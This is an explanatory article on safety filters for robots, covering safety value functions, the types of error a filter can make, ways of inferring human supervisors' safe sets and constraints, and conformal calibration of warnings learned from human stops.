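# Safety filters for learning-enabled robots: objective safety and judged safety

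## How a safety filter works and how its judgement can be wrong

A safety filter is a part of a robot's control system that checks each command before the motors carry it out, and replaces the command if it could lead to an accident. Engineers use filters with controllers that they cannot fully verify, such as a person with a joystick, a complex planning program or, increasingly, a neural network that has learned its task from demonstrations or by trial and error. For example, a vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and nobody can prove by inspecting it that it will never sweep a glass off a table. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a paper on training such models to work alongside a filter, describes adding a filter as a common approach.

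A safety filter lets engineers train the *task policy*, the controller that pursues the robot's goal, for performance alone. They leave safety to the filter, a smaller component that they can analyse separately. They need not repeat that analysis each time they change the task policy, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial from aerospace engineering, where the technique is called runtime assurance.

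A filter works from a model of how the robot moves, a description of what counts as an accident, and sensor readings. If any of these is wrong, the filter can halt a robot that was in no danger, or pass a command that makes a crash certain.

### When a robot is safe

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s straight towards a wall, and its brakes can decelerate it at 2 m/s². The terms used here come from *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings many filter designs under one scheme. The robot's *state* is the information needed to predict its motion, here its distance to the wall and its speed. The *command* is the acceleration or braking that the controller picks in each control cycle. A *disturbance* is any influence on the motion that the controller does not pick, such as wind, a worn motor or effects that the equations leave out. The *failure set* contains all states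 that count as failure, here every state in which the robot has driven into the wall.

A robot can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. Braking from speed v at rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, which for this robot is 1 m. If it is 0.8 m from the wall, it has not yet collided, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues use the same example of a vehicle heading for a wall to discuss inevitable collision states, and their extreme case is a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives a steering example in which a driver misjudges a bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be past the point where any steering can keep it there.

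The engineer needs a set of states that the robot never has to leave. A set is *controlled-invariant* if some control policy, started anywhere in the set, keeps the state inside it forever. A controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states is a *safe set*. Safe sets are easy to find. For example, the states in which the robot stands still short of the wall form one, because the robot can stay there by never moving, though Hsu and colleagues suspect that such a robot would not satisfy some customers.

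The *maximal safe set*, or viability kernel, is more useful. It contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For a robot approaching the wall, these are the states in which the distance is at least v²/4, the stopping distance under full braking. The set is controlled-invariant because the distance and v²/4 both shrink at the rate v under full braking, so a robot that starts with enough room to stop can always keep enough.

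### The safety value function

Few robots come with a stopping-distance formula. The general method is to compute a *safety value function* V, which assigns every state a number and satisfies the recursion

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here x is the state, u the command, d the disturbance, and f the function that gives the next state. The margin g(x) measures how far the current state is from failure. It is negative inside the failure set, and in the example it is the distance to the wall. The inner part of the formula finds the worst disturbance for each command, then selects the command whose worst case is least bad. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that worst-case value and the current margin, so a robot that hits the wall cannot make up for it by backing away afterwards. V(x) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will have under the best control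 and the worst disturbance. States where V(x) is zero or more make up the maximal safe set. If V(x) is negative, no policy can rule out a failure.

V appears on both sides of the formula, so the computation starts from V = g and applies the formula repeatedly, looking one time step further ahead with each pass. For the robot at 0.8 m and 2 m/s, with quarter-second steps and no disturbance, the starting value is 0.8. The braking robot covers 0.44 m in the first quarter-second, so the first pass lowers the value to 0.36. The second pass gives 0.05, which still looks safe. The third gives −0.14 and the fourth −0.20, which means the robot needs 20 cm more room to stop than it has. Further passes don't change the value, because the robot would have stopped by then.

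Computers usually do this by dividing the state space into a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. A humanoid has far more, so for such robots researchers approximate V with a neural network or settle for a smaller safe set that they can compute.

### The parts of a filter

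The *monitor* checks commands. In a filter that uses V, it predicts the state that the task policy's command would lead to and looks up the value there. At 3 m from the wall, the value is well above zero and the robot drives on. In the last control cycle before the 1 m mark, the predicted value turns negative. The *intervention rule* then determines what happens to the command. In the simplest case, it switches control to the *fallback policy*, which here is full braking.

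Some monitors do not use V. In every cycle, they simulate carrying out the task policy's command once and applying the fallback policy from then on, and check whether the robot stops before reaching the wall. Their judgement therefore depends on what the fallback can do, rather than on everything the robot can do. If the fallback brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the monitor will require 2 m of room even though the robot could stop in 1 m.

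According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most intervention rules are binary: the filter either passes the command through unchanged or overrides it, by substituting the fallback's command or shifting the original to a permitted one. Wabersich and colleagues define the ideal filter as the one that respects the constraints while changing the commands as little as possible over the whole run. Switching outright to the fallback is simple, but if the task policy keeps steering the robot towards a wall, control flips back and forth at the safety boundary and the robot jerks. Control barrier functions make the motion smoother by limiting how fast the robot may approach the boundary.

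Whatever rule it uses, the filter allows only commands after which the fallback would still work, so the robot can always fall back. Hsu and colleagues turn this argument into a general theorem about safety filters.

### Objective and judged safety

A safety filter's judgement depends on a model of the system. Wabersich and colleagues state that every method they cover relies on one, and they assume that the state can be measured directly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system deviates significantly from the model.

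A robot is *objectively safe* if it can still avoid every real failure, given how it and its surroundings actually behave. *Judged safety* is what a filter or a person concludes about the robot's safety from their own model, specification and observations. For the robot moving at 2 m/s, the boundary of objective safety is 1 m from the wall, regardless of what anyone has programmed.

Suppose the engineer set the braking deceleration in the filter's model to 1 m/s². The filter then intervenes 2 m from the wall. Any intervention between 2 m and 1 m is a *false alarm*, because the robot is objectively safe and could have driven on. If the engineer set the deceleration to 4 m/s² instead, the filter waits until 0.5 m. The robot crossed the objective boundary a quarter of a second earlier, and the filter's failure to act there is a *miss*. Braking late still reduces the speed at which the robot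 hits the wall from 2 m/s to 1.4 m/s.

Both filters are subject to *model error*, which means their model of the dynamics is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) produced this error deliberately in *When World Models Lie*. They trained filters on images from 1,500 simulated drives of a small car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The existing filter designs they tested let the car run into an obstacle. One of those designs treats disagreement among several networks as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, but the networks' predictions kept agreeing until the collision because they were all wrong in the same way. For the robot at the wall, a speed of 3 m/s instead of 2 m/s would increase the stopping distance from 1 m to 2.25 m.

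*Perception error* is a wrong estimate of the current state. Suppose a filter models the brakes correctly, but its distance sensor reads 0.3 m too far. If it intervenes when the reading is 1 m, the true distance is 0.7 m, and the robot hits the wall at 1.1 m/s. A delay has the same effect, since at 2 m/s a reading that is 0.15 s old is 0.3 m out. Cao and Bansal tested filters on a real robot arm with camera images about two-thirds of a second old. Their own filter, which compares each prediction with what the cameras then show, rescued twice as many failing runs as the best existing design they tested. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) introduces perception error deliberately, by giving the filter false clearances while scoring hazards on the true geometry.

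Errors can cancel each other out. With the faulty sensor, the filter that assumes the brakes deliver 1 m/s² intervenes at a reading of 2 m. The true distance is 1.7 m, and the robot stops with 0.7 m to spare. It has no collisions, but if someone then corrects the brake figure but not the sensor, it starts hitting the wall. A run of safe outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the filter's model and sensors are right.

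*Approximation error* comes from inexact computation and can occur even when the dynamics, failure set and state are correct. The gentle fallback that requires 2 m is an example that errs on the side of caution. Learned value functions can be too cautious or not cautious enough. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, note that the network's output may not match its training target, both on states like those it was trained on and on new ones.

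The target itself is usually a little off, too. The recursion for V does not reliably pull a wrong first guess towards the right answer, so researchers train on a modified version that mixes in the present margin, weighted by a discount factor γ below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, explains that the solution approaches the true V as γ approaches 1. When γ is below 1, the solution is too optimistic. In the braking example with quarter-second steps, γ = 0.9 moves the boundary from 1 m to about 0.82 m, and γ = 0.99 moves it to about 0.98 m.

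The remaining kind of error is *specification error*, in which the filter uses the wrong failure set. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. A filter that checks only the clearance between the arm and the pitcher will approve a motion that drags the pitcher off the table. If the robot had registered the cord and still pulled the pitcher down, the fault would instead lie in the prediction or in the constraint built on it.

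An experiment in *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a failure set that is too narrow. The researchers gave a collision check the exact geometry of a simulated scene and used it to screen a robot's movements in 400 trials. The check reduced the number of trials with harmful contacts from 52 to 11. It reduced the number in which an object slipped, fell or lost its support only from 56 to 49, because an object such as a cup can fall without the arm colliding with anything.

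### Counting the errors

A filter either passes a command or intervenes, and the command either would or would not keep the robot objectively safe, which gives four combinations. Shan and colleagues report counts for all four for their filter, Safe-Guard, a small network that takes as input the scene, a planned movement of about a second, and a predicted image of the result. They tested it on 300 planned movements, 100 of which led to a recorded hazard when the robot carried them out. The table gives their counts in brackets.

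| | Command keeps the robot safe | Command makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Filter intervenes | False alarm (10) | Correct intervention (94) |
| Filter passes the command | Correct pass (190) | Miss (6) |

The two success rates, 94% of hazards caught and 95% of safe movements passed, average 94.5%. Guessing would score 50%. Ten general-purpose AI models that answered the same questions without special training scored at most 73.0%.

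A third of the test movements were hazardous. In ordinary use the share would presumably be much smaller, so more of the filter's interventions would be false alarms. If one movement in a hundred were hazardous, the same error rates would produce about five false alarms for every correct intervention.

The test also uses a shorter horizon than objective safety. A movement counts as hazardous if something goes wrong while it lasts or an object falls within half a second of its release, so a movement that makes an accident two seconds later unavoidable counts as safe. This may partly explain why judging each movement correctly did not prevent every accident. In 80 simulated trials, hazards occurred in 17 without a filter, in 5 with Safe-Guard, and in 2 with an artificial detector that rejected exactly the hazardous movements. When movements were rejected at random, equally often, hazards occurred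 in 15 trials.

The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how much harm each causes. In Hobbs and colleagues' example of lift doors, failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious, while a needless stop means that somebody takes the stairs. For a learned task policy, a false alarm has a less obvious drawback. Each correction can push the robot into situations that its training demonstrations did not cover, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* points out, and the policy may perform worse there.

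### Why objective does not mean absolute

If a robot must not hit a wall and brakes at 2 m/s², the boundary at 1 m is a physical fact, but both conditions involve a choice. Suppose that the floor is wet in one run in a hundred, which halves the braking. If the robot must be safe on every floor it may encounter, the boundary moves out to 2 m, and the filter that intervened there was right. If the requirement is that failures stay below 5%, the boundary can remain at 1 m and occasional crashes are allowed.

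A safety guarantee covers a stated class of failures under stated operating conditions, which the driverless-car industry calls the operational design domain. Hsu and colleagues therefore reject the common complaint that such guarantees promise "absolute safety".

The list of harms a filter must prevent matters just as much. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds. Its controller ignored the liquid, which tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A stop that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. If spills count as failures, the fast stop was a failure, and the arm has to start braking sooner. Similarly, if the robot in the wall example carries a glass that spills at any braking above 1 m/s², then at 1.5 m from the wall it can no longer avoid both the collision and the spill.

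People decide which outcomes count as unsafe, and their lists differ. Shan and colleagues count a sharp object within 5 cm of a model animal as a hazard, but not near-contact or a failed task. Hobbs and colleagues include mission failure among the losses that a safety requirement may rule out. By that definition, a filter that stops the robot too often can itself cause a failure.

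## A human supervisor who steps in while the robot is still safe

A person who watches a robot and takes over when it seems about to crash is acting as a safety filter. Like other safety filters, they rely on a model of how the robot moves, and their model can be wrong. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) describes such a supervisor mathematically and shows how to infer what they consider safe from when they take over. The researchers then tested whether people interrupt robots less often if the robots stay within what the supervisor considers safe. They wanted to save supervisors' attention, since if one driver looks after a fleet of delivery robots, every unnecessary rescue takes time away from the other robots.

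### The supervisor as a filter

Research in cognitive science suggests that people predict how objects will move by roughly simulating them in their heads. McPherson and colleagues assume that supervisors do the same with robots. The robot's true dynamics f determine the safety value function V, the smallest future margin to failure under the best control. The supervisor imagines different dynamics, f_S, which lead to a different value function, V_S. The supervisor may also want a safety margin μ, so they step in when V_S falls to μ, even if the true V is still well above zero.

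Suppose a person supervises the robot that drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. The supervisor believes its brakes deliver 1 m/s², the value the overcautious filter used in the previous section, but they actually deliver 2 m/s². If the supervisor also wants half a metre to spare, they take control 2.5 m from the wall, 1.5 m before the robot has to brake.

The *idealized supervisor* always steps in at exactly μ. McPherson and colleagues also require this supervisor to be conservative, meaning that V_S is at most μ wherever the true V is zero or less. Such a supervisor raises false alarms but never lets the robot leave the true safe set.

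Real people don't step in at exactly the same point every time, so in the noisy version of the model the supervisor steps in at μ + w. The noise term w represents misjudged distances and uneven reaction times, and is drawn afresh for each judgement from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

### Inferring the boundary from interventions

We cannot observe a person's V_S directly, but a computer can record the robot's state each time the person intervenes. If V_S were known, the maximum-likelihood estimate of μ, the value that makes the recorded interventions most probable, would be the average of the values of V_S at those states, and the estimate of σ² would be their variance.

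To find V_S, McPherson and colleagues compute a library of value functions, one for each of several beliefs the supervisor might hold about the robot. They fit μ and σ for each candidate and keep the one that makes the interventions most probable. A candidate's maximum likelihood for p interventions is (2πeσ²)^(−p/2), so the most probable candidate is the one with the smallest fitted σ.

Suppose the supervisor at the wall takes over three times, each time at a different speed. The last two columns give the margin that would remain after full braking, under two beliefs about the brakes.

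| Speed | Distance at takeover | Margin if brakes deliver 2 m/s² | Margin if brakes deliver 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.1 m | 0.85 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.4 m | 1.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 m/s | 5.0 m | 2.75 m | 0.5 m |
| Estimate of σ | | 0.80 m | 0.08 m |

This supervisor's margins in the third column vary, whereas someone who knew the true brakes and liked a generous margin would take over at about the same margin each time. The best fit is therefore a supervisor who believes the brakes are weak, with μ at 0.5 m. The fit requires interventions at several speeds, because at a single speed underestimating the brakes can't be distinguished from preferring a large margin.

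The robots in the study were simulated cars that moved at a constant 3 units per second and could only steer, at up to 1 radian per second. The candidates in the library differed in the maximum turning rate, from 0 to 3 radians per second. One participant's interventions best fitted a rate of 0.75, as if the car's tightest circle had a radius of 4 units instead of 3. With an obstacle of radius 1 dead ahead, someone who believed this would think the car had to start turning at least 3 units from the obstacle's centre, when 2.65 units would be enough, before adding any margin.

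### Why an earlier turn prevents needless interventions

The robots in such a team avoid most obstacles on their own but occasionally fail to notice one. The supervisor cannot see what a robot has detected, only how it moves. If robots follow the true safe set, they turn away at the last possible moment. By then they have crossed the supervisor's boundary and look just like robots that have missed the obstacle, so the supervisor steps in.

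McPherson and colleagues call an intervention a *false positive* if the robot had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it unaided. This differs slightly from a false alarm as defined earlier. A robot that has not detected an obstacle may still be objectively safe because it could turn away in time, but it will not, so the supervisor is right to step in.

Their remedy is to make every robot steer away from each obstacle it has detected as soon as V_S falls to μ, the supervisor's boundary. A robot then never crosses the boundary of an obstacle it has detected. If the supervisor sees a robot cross, it cannot have detected the obstacle and needs help. The idealized supervisor steps in only then, so there are no false positives.

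The proof holds only if the robot can stay inside the supervisor's safe set. It can do so if the supervisor underestimates its agility, since a car that can turn at 1 radian per second can also turn at 0.75. A supervisor who overestimates its agility may place the boundary where a crash is already unavoidable, and a robot that waits until it reaches that boundary to turn will hit the obstacle.

The argument holds equally well if the robots turn earlier than the supervisor requires. That caution would also prevent the false positives without learning an individual's boundary, though learning it can shorten the detours.

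With a noisy supervisor, some false positives remain. If the robots turn exactly at μ, half of the supervisor's interventions will come before the robots begin to turn. McPherson and colleagues suggest turning at μ + 2σ instead, which would prevent over 97% of the interventions but require wider detours.

### The experiment

The team recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29. Each participant first drove a simulated car with the keyboard for a minute to get a feel for it. They then watched scenes in which a car headed for an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The algorithm used these choices to fit their boundary. Finally, they supervised teams of cars that shuttled across a screen with ten obstacles. Each time a car approached an obstacle, the car had an 80% chance of detecting it. Participants could remove an obstacle with a click, and a new one then appeared elsewhere.

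McPherson's doctoral thesis, *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (2022), adds that players lost as many points for a crash as they earned for a delivery, and lost half as many for a removal. A click is therefore worthwhile only if the car is more likely than not to have failed to detect the obstacle. That chance is 20% before the car's motion provides any evidence, so a sensible player waits to see whether the car turns.

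Each team of cars used one of three safe sets. The standard set was based on the true dynamics and obstacle sizes. The learned set was the participant's own, and the cars turned at μ. The conservative set was based on the true dynamics but doubled the size of each obstacle, and it was the same for every participant.

If a participant intervened in a state inside a team's safe set, that team's cars would not yet have turned there, and the participant would step in needlessly. The model therefore predicts that, across the three teams, the share of the 440 interventions from the earlier phase that fall inside a team's safe set should match that team's relative number of false positives.

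| Safe set | Interventions inside the set | Predicted false positives, relative to standard | Average false positives per trial | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 100% | 12.54 | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 55.4% | 7.31 | 58.3% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 29% | 4.68 | 37.3% |

The figure of 220 is half of 440 by assumption, since the cars turned at the average of each person's interventions. The prediction for the learned set came close. For the conservative set, the model predicted about 3.6 false positives per trial, and participants made 29% more. By the same calculation, cars that turned at μ + 2σ would cause only about 0.3 false positives per trial, but the team did not test this setting.

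The learned set produced significantly fewer false positives than the standard set (p = 0.0328), and so did the conservative set (p < 0.01). The conservative set averaged fewer false positives than the learned set, but the difference was not significant. A buffer that ignored individual differences did at least as well as one fitted to the individual, as expected from the proof.

The learned set gave 9 of the 11 participants in the analysis shorter detours, and McPherson and colleagues had hoped that participants would prefer it for that reason. Questionnaire answers were indistinguishable from neutral (p = 0.8). The researchers suspect that participants cared more about being able to tell what the cars were going to do than about short routes. Some participants' learned sets also resembled the conservative set, which left those participants little to choose between.

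Participants also did not report significantly more trust in cars with the learned set than in cars with the standard one (p = 0.21). A sample this small could have missed a modest effect on either question.

The researchers also recorded completed trips and collisions but published no figures for them, so it is unclear whether participants who intervened less often also let more cars crash. One could test whether the personal fit contributes anything by giving participants a team that uses somebody else's learned set.

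### Supervisors who step in too late

The model assumes that supervisors never overestimate a robot's agility so much that they step in too late. This assumption rules out the dangerous kind of error, and the study's own data give some reason to doubt it.

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people, but their analysis of false positives includes only 11, and their test statistics for trust imply 10. They explain neither gap. Their only stated exclusion rule removes participants whose learned sets were not conservative, meaning people who seemed to think the cars could turn more sharply than they really could. If this rule accounts for the participant missing from the false-positive analysis, one recruit in 12 violated the assumption that learned sets are conservative, and the experiment tested the method only on people who met it.

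Of the 440 recorded interventions, 397 fell inside the standard set, where the car could still turn away. The other 43, about 10%, came when it no longer could. The noisy model allows for this because w can be negative, so a supervisor who is cautious on average can still step in too late. In the team game, a late click could still save the car because it removed the obstacle, which a driver who can only grab the steering wheel cannot do.

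Drivers sometimes fail to act even while looking at the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object, although the researchers had explained the system's limits and used reminders to keep drivers attentive.

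These drivers probably had a fair idea of how well their car could brake and swerve, but they wrongly expected the automation to do it. The supervisor model can't represent this error, because f_S describes what a robot can do, not what it will do. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* also lists drivers' overreliance on automation among the contributing factors found in investigations of real crashes.

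The assumption that σ is constant is also doubtful. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that drivers' response times to steering failures depend on how severe the failure is and how mentally occupied the driver is. Their model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible scenarios. McPherson and colleagues fitted each participant's boundary while that person watched a single approaching car, then used it while the same person watched a whole team.

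Whether a person counts as conservative also depends on which disturbances the true V has to allow for. In a comparison on 60 recorded encounters in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026), human drivers spent 39% of the time in states that the reachability computation classed as unsafe, but none of them hit a cyclist. Reachability computations usually guard against the worst that the other party could do, whereas drivers rely on cyclists not to swerve into their path. The drivers' boundary may therefore be sensible in most encounters but fail when a cyclist falls.

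Needless interventions happen on real roads, but they are hard to count. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of driving automation. One driver took over before the car had made a turn, and his passenger said that "it would have turned, but it looked scary". Once a driver has taken over, nobody can check what the car would have done. The simulation avoided this problem because the computer had data on which obstacles each car had detected.

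Later models of supervisors partly relax the assumption. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a method for training driving software under human supervision, the expert may fail to take over after an unsafe action, with a probability of at most κ at each step. A small κ can describe occasional lapses, but not a supervisor who overestimates the brakes and so misses the same situation nearly every time.

Other researchers predict interventions without assuming that the person computes a safe set. *MILE* (2025) includes a user study with a real robot in which people intervened around 30–40% of the time. Its model was better at predicting when they would intervene than a neural network trained on their earlier interventions.

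A supervisor also steps in some time after judging that it is unsafe to continue. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, therefore had annotators mark the earlier moment when continuing became unsafe, and trained a warning system on those labels. The delay matters little for McPherson and colleagues' purpose, because a robot designed to avoid interruptions needs to predict when the supervisor will act, not when they began to worry.

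### What safe behaviour reveals

McPherson and colleagues knew where the obstacles were and inferred what the supervisor believed about the dynamics. In *inverse constraint learning*, researchers watch an expert complete tasks safely and infer what the expert is avoiding. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that under ideal conditions this method recovers all the states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure, rather than the failure set itself, such as the location of a tree.

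An expert who never hits the tree also never enters a state that makes hitting it inevitable, so the demonstrations include neither kind of state and provide no way to distinguish them. Qadri and colleagues confirmed this approximately in simulation, using about 200 demonstrations of a car steering around a circular obstacle. When they limited the car's speed control and steering more tightly, the inferred region grew, even though the obstacle stayed the same.

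What a robot learns this way therefore applies to the vehicle the expert was driving. An expert whose brakes deliver 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, and so will never be 0.8 m from a wall at that speed. A robot with brakes twice as strong could stop from there in 0.5 m, but it will treat the state as forbidden if it learned from this driver. A safe set inferred from a supervisor has the same limitation, so one would have to refit it after upgrading the robot.

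*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) drops the requirement that the dynamics be known. The method learns the dynamics from the same safe demonstrations and uses them to simulate nearby alternatives that would have earned the expert more reward. Since the expert did not take these alternatives, they probably violate a constraint. Errors in the learned dynamics can distort the inferred constraint, and the paper analyzes how sensitive the result is to them.

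### Inverse safety filtering

In the supervision game, a car that turns early shows the supervisor that it has seen the obstacle. McPherson builds on this in his thesis by choosing motions that give an observer early evidence of what the robot will do. In one of his examples, where the robot is heading for the right-hand destination of two, it takes three times as long to move visibly towards it on an ordinary path as on a path chosen this way.

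The observer can also be another robot. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two robots carrying a piece of furniture together, only one of which knows about an obstacle. The other works out where the obstacle is from how the first robot's safety filter changes its commands.

The filter uses a control barrier function h, here the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius of the zone to avoid. In each time step, h may shrink by at most a fraction γ. If the planned command would break this rule, the filter substitutes the closest command that obeys it. The observer sees both commands. For the simple robots in the study, their difference points directly away from the obstacle, so the observer can infer the obstacle's direction. The observer can also infer its distance, because the filter changes the command no more than necessary and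 h therefore shrinks by exactly the fraction γ.

Suppose the radius is 1 m and γ is one half. A robot moves 2 m forward in one step while its filter holds it back. If t is the remaining distance to the obstacle's centre, then

t² − 1 = ½ ((t + 2)² − 1)

which simplifies to t² − 4t − 5 = 0. The solutions are 5 and −1, and only 5 makes sense. The obstacle's centre is 5 m ahead, and h has dropped from 48 to 24. Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one positive solution for obstacles of this kind, provided that the filter is actually changing the command and the robot can move in every relevant direction. While the filter is idle, the observer learns nothing.

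Locating the obstacle is harder when the robots must also keep a fixed distance from each other, because that requirement can alter the command too. The equations then have one unknown too many. Nguyen and colleagues start from the solution for the obstacle alone and search for a nearby one that fits. Their theorem guarantees that the search converges, but not that it converges to the true obstacle. In their test, it found the right place from most starting points.

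In 100 simulated runs with two or three obstacles each, the observers discovered 90% of the obstacles and inferred none that were not there, with an average of 0.1 collisions. With a filter that reacts only at the edge of the forbidden zone, discoveries fell to 19% and average collisions rose to 5.6, mainly because the uninformed robot had already hit the obstacle by the time its partner swerved. Like the cars that followed the standard set, these robots had information about the obstacle, but their movements revealed it too late. The method also worked on two four-legged robots joined by a rope, although each could access the other's filtered commands directly instead of estimating them from the other's movements.

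A robot would find it much harder to infer a human supervisor's beliefs this way, because the calculation requires the planned command, the radius and γ, and a person who grabs the controls supplies none of them. Even when the partner is another robot, the observer learns only what the partner believes, so if the partner's map shows an obstacle that does not exist, both robots will steer around it.

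## Robots that learn from people when to stop

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) record the states in which a person stops a robot and build a warning system that raises an alarm in similar states. They don't need to explain why the person stepped in, whereas McPherson and colleagues had to work out how the supervisor thought the robot moved. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down the failure set, such as surgery in which a robot must handle soft tissue gently, or drone flights near people who tolerate different speeds.

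### Setting a threshold from past stops

The robot first performs its task many times with its existing policy, if possible in simulation, where crashes do no damage. A person watches and ends a run as soon as the robot seems unsafe. The researchers keep the final state of each stopped run, called the *error state*. They choose ε, the share of such runs that the warning system is allowed to miss.

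*Conformal calibration* turns past examples into a threshold that keeps the chance of an error below a chosen level. Suppose a person has stopped the robot from the earlier examples, driving at 2 m/s towards a wall, in nine runs. The distances to the wall were 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 2.4 m. Each state needs a *score* that is low if the state resembles those in which the person stops the robot, and here the distance itself will do. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

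k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

and N is the number of examples. With nine stops and ε = 0.2, k is 8, so the system warns whenever the robot is within 1.8 m of the wall.

The method assumes that the original nine runs and the next run that the person stops are *exchangeable*, which means that the ten runs were equally likely to occur in any order. The new distance is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the ten. If it is among the smallest eight, it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the original nine. The chance that the warning comes no later than the person's stop is therefore 80%.

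The argument holds however the distances are distributed. It also holds for a badly chosen score, though such a score causes more false alarms. It does require enough examples. With nine stops, it doesn't work for an ε below 1/10, because k would then be 10, which is more than the number of stops.

The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine stops the engineer might have collected. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out the same limitation in its own detector. If the stops are independent, about one set in five will produce a threshold that catches fewer than 70% of later stops.

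### The warning system

A drone's state includes many more variables than its distance to a wall, so Feldman and colleagues score each state by its distance to the nearest recorded error state. This score would be useless for the error states themselves, since each is at distance zero from itself. The usual remedy is to set some examples aside for calibration, but if there are only 25, that leaves few for computing the score.

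The method measures the distance from each error state to the nearest other error state, and takes the k-th smallest of these distances as a radius r. The *suspected unsafe region* contains every state within r of an error state. For the nine stops at the wall, eight of the distances are 0.1 m and one is 0.6 m, so r is 0.1 m. The region runs from 1.0 to 1.9 m and from 2.3 to 2.5 m, so an approaching robot sets off the alarm at 2.5 m.

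The comparison is slightly uneven because a new error state has nine possible neighbours and each old one has only eight. Counting the new state as a possible neighbour of the old ones would correct this, and it could only shorten their distances. Leaving it out can therefore make r larger but never smaller, so the guarantee still holds. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, the region will on average contain between 80% and 88% of future error states. A refined score also subtracts the distance to the nearest state from a safe run, which reduces false alarms.

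The guarantee extends from single states to whole runs. Any run that the person would stop ends in an error state, so if that state lies in the region, the alarm has sounded by then. But an alarm at the last moment counts as a success, so the guarantee does not ensure any time to react. Feldman and colleagues suggest that labellers stop runs early or mark a state several time steps before the failure.

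The failure detectors in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) limit false alarms rather than misses. Their thresholds are set from successful runs, so they need no examples of failure. A detector could meet this limit by never raising an alarm, just as it could meet Feldman and colleagues' limit on misses by always raising one.

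### Agreement with the labels

The calibration uses only the person's stops. Suppose a second person overestimates the brakes and stops the robot at half the first person's distances, from 0.55 to 1.2 m. With distance to the wall again as the score, the threshold becomes 0.9 m, and the system will anticipate this person's stops just as reliably. But the robot needs 1 m to stop, so if it brakes when the alarm sounds, it hits the wall at 0.6 m/s. The guarantee covers agreement with the person's labels, so it covers objective safety only to the extent that those labels reflect it.

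The same gap appears in medicine. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) studied skin conditions on which doctors disagreed. They calibrated a system on the doctors' majority votes so that its list of possible diagnoses would include the right one 72% of the time. The system fell short of that target by an average of 10% when measured against the doctors' individual opinions.

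*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that noisy labels typically make calibrated sets larger than necessary, so the sets still cover the true labels, except in a few cases that involve adversarial noise. This helps if a person's reactions are merely uneven, but it helps little if the person consistently stops the robot too late, because then the warning zone shrinks.

### Tests with drones

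In one simulated experiment, a drone's planner did not know about four obstacles, and 52% of its flights ended in a collision. The computer ended each flight on impact, so the labels recorded physical facts. Feldman and colleagues fitted the warning system to 25 crashes with ε = 0.2. In 50 test flights, the system often raised the alarm, and no collisions occurred. Of several standard classifiers tested on the same data, only a random forest adjusted for the imbalance between safe and unsafe examples did about as well.

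In another experiment, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated drone flights towards a gate and stopped 45 in which the drone seemed to have veered too far to pass through. The warning system used small camera images, each compressed to 400 numbers. Over 20 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed below ε for every compression method. A miss here means that the system disagreed with the researcher's forecast, not that the drone missed the gate.

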